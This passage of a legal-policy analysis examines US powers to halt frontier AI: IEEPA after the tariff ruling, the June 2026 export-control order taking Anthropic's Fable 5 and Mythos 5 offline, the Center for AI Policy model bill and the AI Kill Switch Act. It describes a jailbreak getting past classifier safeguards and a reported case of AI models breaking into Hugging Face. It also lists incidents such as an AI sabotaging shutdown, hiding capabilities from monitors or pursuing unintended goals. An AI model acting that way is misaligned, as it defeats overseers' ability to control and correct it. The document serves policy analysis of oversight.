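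The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on it and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A developer can therefore cite the refusal to exempt emergency laws as the view of three justices, but not as a binding rule.

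The ruling leaves the Act's power to stop transactions largely intact. In a dissent quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that nobody disputed the president's power to impose quotas or even total embargoes. So a president may be able to ban a country's goods entirely but not charge a 10 per cent tariff on them. For AI, a simple order forbidding a foreign transaction is therefore much safer legally than a novel measure, such as a fee on every large training run or a national licensing system based on the word "regulate".

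If a president used IEEPA to halt a training run inside the United States, the developer would point out that no president had done so before. Six justices supported this argument from novelty in the tariff case. The government would answer that the Act expressly lets the president prohibit the use of property, and that stopping a computation, unlike imposing a tariff, does not use Congress's power to tax.

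How the justices would vote is hard to predict. Gorsuch complained that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad safety laws generously in earlier cases, including one about a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. Those two justices might do so again if officials could show a real danger to the public. Some of the justices who voted to uphold the tariffs might trust the president's judgment.

Winning in court could also take too long. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their own decisions on hold (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case, more than ten months after Trump announced the tariffs aimed at trade deficits. An AI developer could lose as much time even if it won.

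### Two training runs

Suppose a company in Ohio is training a model on 100,000 chips it owns. Its shareholders, lenders and customers are all American. Officials think the finished model could break into banks' computer systems, and they know foreign hackers want the weights. The president declares an emergency and orders the company to stop training.

The declaration might survive, because the hackers are a foreign threat. The order should fail, because no foreigner has an interest in the chips, the weights or the electricity. The president could freeze the hackers' property and forbid Americans to deal with them, but this would not stop the training run. He could also try to block a sale of the weights abroad, although the company might invoke the exemption for information.

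Few large developers are entirely American, and officials could look for a small foreign connection, such as a German engineer's shares in the company. The words "any interest" could be read to cover those shares, but that reading would extend the Act to almost every large American company. After the tariff ruling, a court would probably hesitate to accept such an expansion.

Now suppose the developer rents 60,000 of the chips from a British cloud company, which owns them and keeps them in Ohio. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 8 per cent of the developer and has promised it another $5 billion. The developer also sells access to its existing models in Germany and Japan.

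The president's best chance of stopping the run is to forbid anyone to use the rented chips, which the Act lets him do because they are foreign property on American soil. The developer would lose 60 per cent of its computing power at once. It could save a checkpoint and continue more slowly on its own 40,000 chips, or look for an American supplier to replace the rented ones.

The president could also freeze the fund's shares and block the $5 billion. If the developer needed that money to pay for electricity, the run might stop within weeks. It is less clear whether he could use the fund's 8 per cent stake to halt the run directly, because under ordinary company law a shareholder does not own the company's machines. The government could cite the Global Relief decision in response, but that case involved a charity, whose assets exist to help its beneficiaries. A developer's chips serve a business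 in which the fund has only a small share. The government's case would be much stronger if the fund owned most of the company or had paid for exclusive rights to the new model.

Sales to Germany and Japan are easier to restrict, apart from the exemption for information. The president could ban them, or allow them only after the developer's models passed safety tests, as LawAI suggests. Neither measure would stop the training run, though losing foreign revenue might make the developer more willing to negotiate.

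The government could not confiscate the American developer's property under IEEPA in either example. It could take the British company's chips only during hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if the president determined that the company had been involved.

Officials who mainly want to keep a model away from foreign users can use export controls without invoking IEEPA. Presidents declared six emergencies under IEEPA between 1983 and 2001 to keep export controls in force when the export law had lapsed. Since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, those controls have not depended on an emergency declaration.

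## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter applying export controls to two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off that night for all customers worldwide, including Americans, and the public version stayed off until 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), knew of no earlier case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

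### The launch, the letter and the shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

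Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next few days, drawing on sources on both sides. Anthropic had told the government several times when it would release Fable 5, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its own researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

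Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without offering details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

In the Axios chronology, the 90-minute deadline was set in the phone call and passed hours before any legal order existed. Anthropic was free to refuse until 5:21 p.m., when the order took effect with no grace period. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), instead describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter.

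Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the approved list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

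On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change".

### How a letter can create a licence requirement

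The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally finds out whether it needs a licence by checking public lists of products, countries and buyers.

An is-informed letter bypasses those lists. The bureau privately tells one company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, without public rulemaking or a prior hearing. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered foreigners everywhere.

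Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not identify any such use of the models, and he applied the requirement to Canadians and Japanese as well. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify worldwide controls on almost any online product.

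The second provision is in the 2018 Act itself. It allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technology, including "by informing a person that a license is required", according to the text published by GovInfo. But the provision applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. Nothing public shows that the government had put either model through that process.

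Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters don't necessarily follow the same procedure as licence applications, which go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. This may be a good answer under the regulation on military intelligence, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could skip the identification process in the statute.

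### How an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Under the deemed-export rule in U.S. export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows a secret design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported the design to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

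Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would also have had to identify, say, a Brazilian student using Fable 5 at a university in Ohio, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many customers had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a business could break the rules if a foreign employee used Fable 5 through a sales tool or a coding program. Lutnick was threatening civil and criminal penalties, so the safe course was to cut off everyone.

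The shutdown also took a security tool away from American allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that they had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. If the order had allowed even a few days for compliance, Anthropic might have kept service running for customers whose staff it could verify. Lutnick's list of approved organisations did something similar two weeks later.

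### Is using a model remotely an export?

The published letter required a licence to export or release "the Mythos or Fable models". If that meant only the weights, Anthropic could have complied by keeping them in the United States and away from foreign employees, while leaving the public service running. The case for a wider shutdown depends on treating each use of the model as an export, which is a doubtful reading of the law.

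A person who uses Fable 5 types a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review points out that a deemed export requires a release of technology, and that in 2016 the bureau said potential access alone does not count. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The House presumably thought existing law did not cover such access.

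Commerce could argue that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd if the possibility of laborious copying made remote use of a model an export when it doesn't make handing over a program one.

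Rozenshtein considers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer could be an export. Most answers contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the answers that do. On this theory, the legality of the order would depend largely on how serious the jailbreak was.

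Other laws would not have been easy to use instead. IEEPA exempts informational materials, and in May 2025 Trump's officials had rescinded a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the export control list.

No developer tested these arguments in court, but one customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies, so a challenger would have needed to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

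### A dangerous jailbreak or ordinary bug-hunting

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the government's side on X on 13 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos 5. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

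Other officials described the order as a last resort. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision (cited in Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

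Anthropic thought the problem was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

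In its later account, the company added that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company or from people it consulted. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but it is unclear how many had read the report. The government has not published its own assessment.

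The two accounts are easier to reconcile if officials cared more about how Amazon's researchers got their result than about the result itself. A safeguard that fails on a harmless request might also fail on a harmful one. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow failures of this kind, so the same standard would stop all new frontier models. That seems a fair criticism of the standard, but it would do little to reassure an official who thinks this model is more dangerous than the others.

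Officials were also right that Anthropic could fix the flaw. Within three weeks, the company had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which helps explain why Anthropic was reluctant to act on the basis of a phone call.

A more serious allegation remains unproven. Nolan notes that Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this suspicion in their conversations. If officials had good evidence that the group had used it, the regulation on military intelligence would fit much better, and they could have shown the evidence to the company in a classified briefing.

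### The suspicion of political targeting

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been fighting for months before the order. After the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation in August. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law,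 and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Many people suspected that the June order was another punishment. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that events proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

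There is also evidence against a link to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied one, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, as Spencer Fane notes, so its concern about powerful models was not limited to Anthropic. But only Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. The public evidence doesn't settle the government's motive.

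### What the order lacked

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, and the public first read it when Bloomberg obtained a copy. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must state its reasons when it makes an order effective immediately.

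The letter also did not say how secure the models had to be to get a licence, though it explained how to apply for one. The order was to last "until further notice". Anthropic could not know whether it faced a delay of a week or a permanent ban.

The order came without a report to Congress, which IEEPA would have required immediately. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had to piece together what happened from public accounts and conversations with experts. In a letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they asked for the order's legal authority and factual basis, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard.

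The withdrawal on 30 June did little to fill these gaps. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, and customers who had lost the service had no say.

Ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models before release. The executive order explicitly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers who hear that answer are unlikely to see the system as entirely voluntary.

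### Whether the order reached training

The order concerned finished models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three acts the order covered, but does not include training: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic kept its chips and weights, and could have continued training a successor to Fable 5 throughout the 18 days.

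The order affected development only indirectly. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who needed either model's weights to improve it would have required a licence. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, and Lutnick removed the restriction for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

A future Commerce secretary could try to use the same rule against a training run. An is-informed letter might name an unfinished model and require a licence before any foreign employee handled its code or checkpoints. This would have a firmer legal basis than the June order, because those employees would have access to the technology itself. It could badly slow a run at a company with many foreign researchers. But American staff could lawfully continue the work, so the rule gives officials no real power to suspend training.

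### The blocking power Anthropic says it wants

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. Under this proposal, officials could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that worsened the other three. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

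Anthropic (2026) set out more detailed options in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month. They would apply to companies that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

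The framework also offers ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary order could take effect first and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another is to let the agency act only on one of the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a fast hearing in court.

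The June order would probably have been unlawful under the strictest version of these rules, because officials acted on Amazon's report and their own judgement, and no independent evaluator had found that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would no doubt see that as an advantage of the proposal. But the rules would also prevent the agency from using secret intelligence that a developer's evaluator had never seen, such as proof that foreign spies were already exploiting a jailbreak. A legislator could keep the court review and the rule that orders lapse, but let the agency present its own evidence, including classified evidence, to a judge.

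Anthropic's proposals also do not cover training runs. They would restrict the release and use of models. Amodei wrote that more aggressive measures might be necessary if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, but he thought it was too early to design such measures.

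## Emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy published its model bill in spring 2024 and a revised version in April 2025. The draft had no sponsor in Congress in mid-2024, and the Center has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work. The bill's emergency provisions cover all four kinds of order: suspending a training run, shutting down a deployed system, immobilising chips and taking custody of weights.

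The 2024 version would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue permits for AI systems that could pose major security risks. A developer would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training a particular system, for possessing the weights and for deployment.

### Who could act, and for how long

The bill would let the president declare an emergency over a national security risk related to AI, according to *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the 2024 text. The declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. This limit is much stronger than the one in the National Emergencies Act, which lets the president continue an emergency just by publishing a notice.

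The agency's head, called the administrator, could act before the president did, but accounts differ on how long such an order could last. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Both could be right if an order could run for up to six months but needed the president's approval within two.

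The Clean Air Act sets a similar time limit, but it requires the regulator to go to court to keep an order in force. Under the model bill, the administrator would instead need approval from the president, who appointed him. The president could stop a rash administrator, but this requirement would not protect a company that both of them wanted to punish.

Under the draft, officials could act before any accident, on a forecast that a model would contribute to a threat such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous AI agents. They could therefore stop a model partway through training. The disadvantage is that a president could describe almost any frontier model as a national security risk.

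The permit rules would have given officials some evidence for a forecast. When judging an application for a training permit, the agency would have considered how the developer expected the model's abilities to grow, and how the developer planned to report surprises to the government and halt the run if necessary. Developers of somewhat less powerful models would have had to test them every month, and to stop training if a model scored 80 per cent on any of the specified benchmarks. The ordinary rules might therefore have stopped a dangerous run without an emergency order.

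### From suspended permits to occupied data centres

The table lists the powers that would be available after the president declared an emergency. Most of the descriptions come from Mowshowitz's reading of the bill. The descriptions of the powers over premises and the power to destroy property come from Chilson's article in Reason.

| Power | Which of the four acts it covers |
|---|---|
| Suspend permits | Suspending a run or shutting down a deployed system, depending on the permit |
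| Stop actions related to frontier AI | Suspending a run or shutting down a deployed system |
| Impose a general moratorium | The same, for many developers at once |
| Require safety precautions | None directly, since the developer may continue if it takes them |
| Limit access to hardware | Immobilising chips |
| Remove unauthorised people from a facility | Immobilising chips, or guarding weights stored there |
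| Take full possession of a location or equipment | Immobilising chips, or taking custody of weights stored there |
| Seize model weights | Taking custody of weights |
| Seize and destroy hardware or software | Goes beyond custody, because the owner cannot get the property back |

The administrator could also take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that he considered necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk.

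Listing the powers separately would help the government in court. Challengers defeated Trump's tariffs by arguing that the statute never mentioned them. That argument would not work against the seizure of model weights, because the draft bill mentions seizing them. The catch-all provision is more vulnerable, since a judge could limit it to measures similar to those listed.

The bill also addresses the major questions doctrine directly. One clause states that Congress intends to delegate authority over the major security risks of advanced AI and that courts should interpret the Act broadly. This might help a little, but a judge would probably care more about whether Congress had named the particular power.

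The power to destroy hardware and models is the hardest of these powers to justify. Officials could usually stop the chips by sealing the room, and deleting every copy of a model would leave a judge with no model to examine. A better draft would allow destruction only after a hearing, unless officials could show that they had no safe way to store the weights.

The draft also set up a registry of high-performance AI hardware, so officials would have known where to find the chips. It made it a crime to buy, sell or even transport a single covered chip without the required form. Chilson presents this as overreach. The rule does seem harsh for someone moving one chip, but a power to seize hardware is of limited use if officials must first find out who has it. The administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals to help carry out an order.

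The registry would not reveal every training run. Jules Robins, who read the draft at Mowshowitz's request, pointed out that a developer might train a frontier model across many scattered computers without gathering a large stock of specialised chips. Mowshowitz expected such training to remain inefficient for some time.

### Penalties, limits on officials and court review

Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony. Mowshowitz gives the penalty for the draft's felonies as 10 to 25 years in prison, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year, so a developer who had never applied for a permit would face a far longer sentence if it kept training after an emergency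 order.

Mowshowitz thought the long sentences were probably acceptable because they applied to people who knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. But the draft also allowed the agency's own employees to be prosecuted if they "willfully and intentionally" refused to perform their duties under the Act. An inspector who thought a seizure was illegal would have to carry it out or risk a trial over its legality. A statute should protect officials who refuse an order in good faith and promptly report their reasons.

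The bill's other limits on officials mainly addressed industry influence. Senior staff could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. The Senate had to confirm the administrator, and the agency had to report to Congress every year. These rules would do little to stop a president from using an emergency to punish a company for political reasons, as many people suspected was happening in June 2026.

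Robins noted that a second official would have legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough. That could help if the head was too close to the companies. A company facing a mistaken shutdown would need someone with the opposite job, such as an official required to argue for lifting the order.

The draft's best-known restriction on judges covered agency rules that made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter. A court could set such a rule aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. An order to halt one training run would not ordinarily be such a rule, so this standard would not apply to it.

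But the distinction between a rule and an order might not protect developers in practice. The administrator could also skip the usual waiting period for congressional review of a new rule if waiting would increase a major security risk. In principle, the agency could tighten a definition to cover a training run already under way. The developer would then need a permit it had never applied for, and would face the stricter standard if it challenged the rule in court.

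The drafters also asked judges to amend any provision they found unconstitutional so that it reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution permitted. Matt Mittelsteadt read this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz considered it good law, though he acknowledged that American courts cannot normally rewrite statutes this way. A judge who found that the power to occupy a data centre needed a warrant requirement might well decline to write one, and officials could lose the power until Congress acted.

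### What changed in 2025

The revised draft was narrower than the 2024 version, which had started monthly testing at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a threshold Mowshowitz thought too low. According to *Center for AI Policy Unveils Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the revised draft exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who made specialised AI with limited applications. It also required independent auditors to confirm that a frontier system had adequate safeguards before the developer could get a deployment permit.

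The higher threshold partly addressed the complaint that the draft covered too much of the industry, but it could leave some dangerous models outside the emergency powers. A company that spent $300 million on a model able to attack power stations would be exempt, even if officials had strong evidence of the danger. A statute could avoid this by exempting smaller developers from permits while keeping them subject to emergency orders.

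In its 2025 announcement, the Center also promised specific procedures for government intervention, "including provisions for compensating innocent parties". It had not mentioned compensation in its announcement of the 2024 draft. Innocent parties would presumably include a hospital that lost its computing service when officials sealed a shared data centre. It is less clear whether they would include a developer that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model.

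Congress could not use the word "innocent" to avoid paying just compensation where the Fifth Amendment requires it. But it could choose to pay for the time lost when a training run is suspended, even though a court would probably award nothing for it. That would give officials a financial reason to keep the suspension short.

### The argument over abuse

The Center wanted emergency powers mainly because it did not trust companies to stop themselves. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe said that private AI companies lack the right incentives to fully address the danger, so the government must be ready to "intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". The drafters were thinking of disasters that could kill millions of people, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or an AI system escaping human control. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025)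 called the revised draft "relatively ambitious" but also something like the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival.

Chilson called the emergency powers "dictatorial". He objected that one official could halt an industry, and that guards could remove people from buildings and seize or destroy what was inside. The administrator could also conduct raids and compel testimony in investigations that Chilson considered speculative. He also objected that the agency would fund itself with the fines and fees it collected, which would encourage it to impose them and make it less dependent on congressional funding.

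Green-Lowe called the emergency powers a reasonable precaution and accused Chilson of exaggerating their duration and the bill's reach. He said the draft explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather-forecasting models. Mowshowitz, however, read the draft as allowing such systems a fast-track application of less than two pages. If so, a weather service would still have needed a permit, and the president might have been able to suspend it. In his letter, Green-Lowe did not dispute what Chilson had written about seizing property or removing people.

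Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". That criticism is strongest against the permits, especially if the agency refused to let a developer publish its model's weights, and weaker against an order to suspend a training run.

Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency and accepted that a government allowed to break the rules in an emergency has a reason to create one. But he asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and thought it would be "rather insane" if the president could not order a project to shut down. He argued that the government already had this power in practice, and that putting it in a statute was better than using it under another name. He thought regular elections provided the democratic control.

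The June 2026 order supports much of that argument, since Lutnick relied on a law written for exports. A president using the Center's draft would at least have had to declare an emergency and ask Congress for more time after a year. But an election is a poor remedy for a company that receives a two-month order three years before the next presidential vote. The company would need a quick hearing before someone the president could not dismiss.

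Chilson's objection to the breadth of the powers is also partly right. The Center's fundraising post *Please Donate to CAIP* described them as "carefully limited". That is a fair description of the one-year deadline, but it is hard to accept for the catch-all. The drafters could have kept the power to act quickly while requiring officials to try the mildest effective measure first. For example, officials might have to suspend one developer's permit before imposing a moratorium on everyone, unless they explained in writing why that would not work.

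### Training and hardware in later bills

Members of Congress have since proposed narrower powers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Representative Trahan's office, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore cover training runs, as the Center's draft would but the AI Kill Switch Act would not. It would also cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Independent auditors who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

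U.S. Senator Sanders took a different approach to hardware in March 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That would slow the growth of computing power but would not stop a training run on chips already installed.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act restrict what a developer may do with a model. The Center's draft also let officials take over the building and the machines, which would matter if a developer ignored a suspension order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could seek heavy fines and prison sentences, but the chips might keep running in the meantime.

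## The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is much narrower than the Center for AI Policy's draft. It would require the biggest AI companies to keep a working way to turn off their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites that attack as one of the problems the bill addresses, though it is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to it.

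### Which companies the bill covers

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that deals with threats to computer networks. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives defines an AI system as "covered technology" if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a developer using 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in about two weeks.

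A company is a "covered entity" only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could exempt the newest models, because the bill could be read as applying it either to each model separately or to the combined revenue from all of a company's covered systems. Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department's June order took offline three days after its release, had earned nothing in 2025. If a court applied the test to each model, the Secretary could not have used the bill against Fable 5 in the year it was released. Combining the revenue would make more sense in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

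The Act would require CISA to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. CISA would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, and how companies make the weights available. It would have no such power to change the definition of a covered incident.

### The duty to keep an off switch

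CISA would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down.

When it writes these rules, CISA must also consider milder measures, such as having a company slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to an earlier version. CISA must consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure as well. It only has to consider these points, so its rules could do little about them.

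The bill also requires CISA to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting systems down. If CISA took the full 180 days, companies might have to comply with binding rules three months before they saw the standards.

### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one.
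2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An occurrence does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its flaws.

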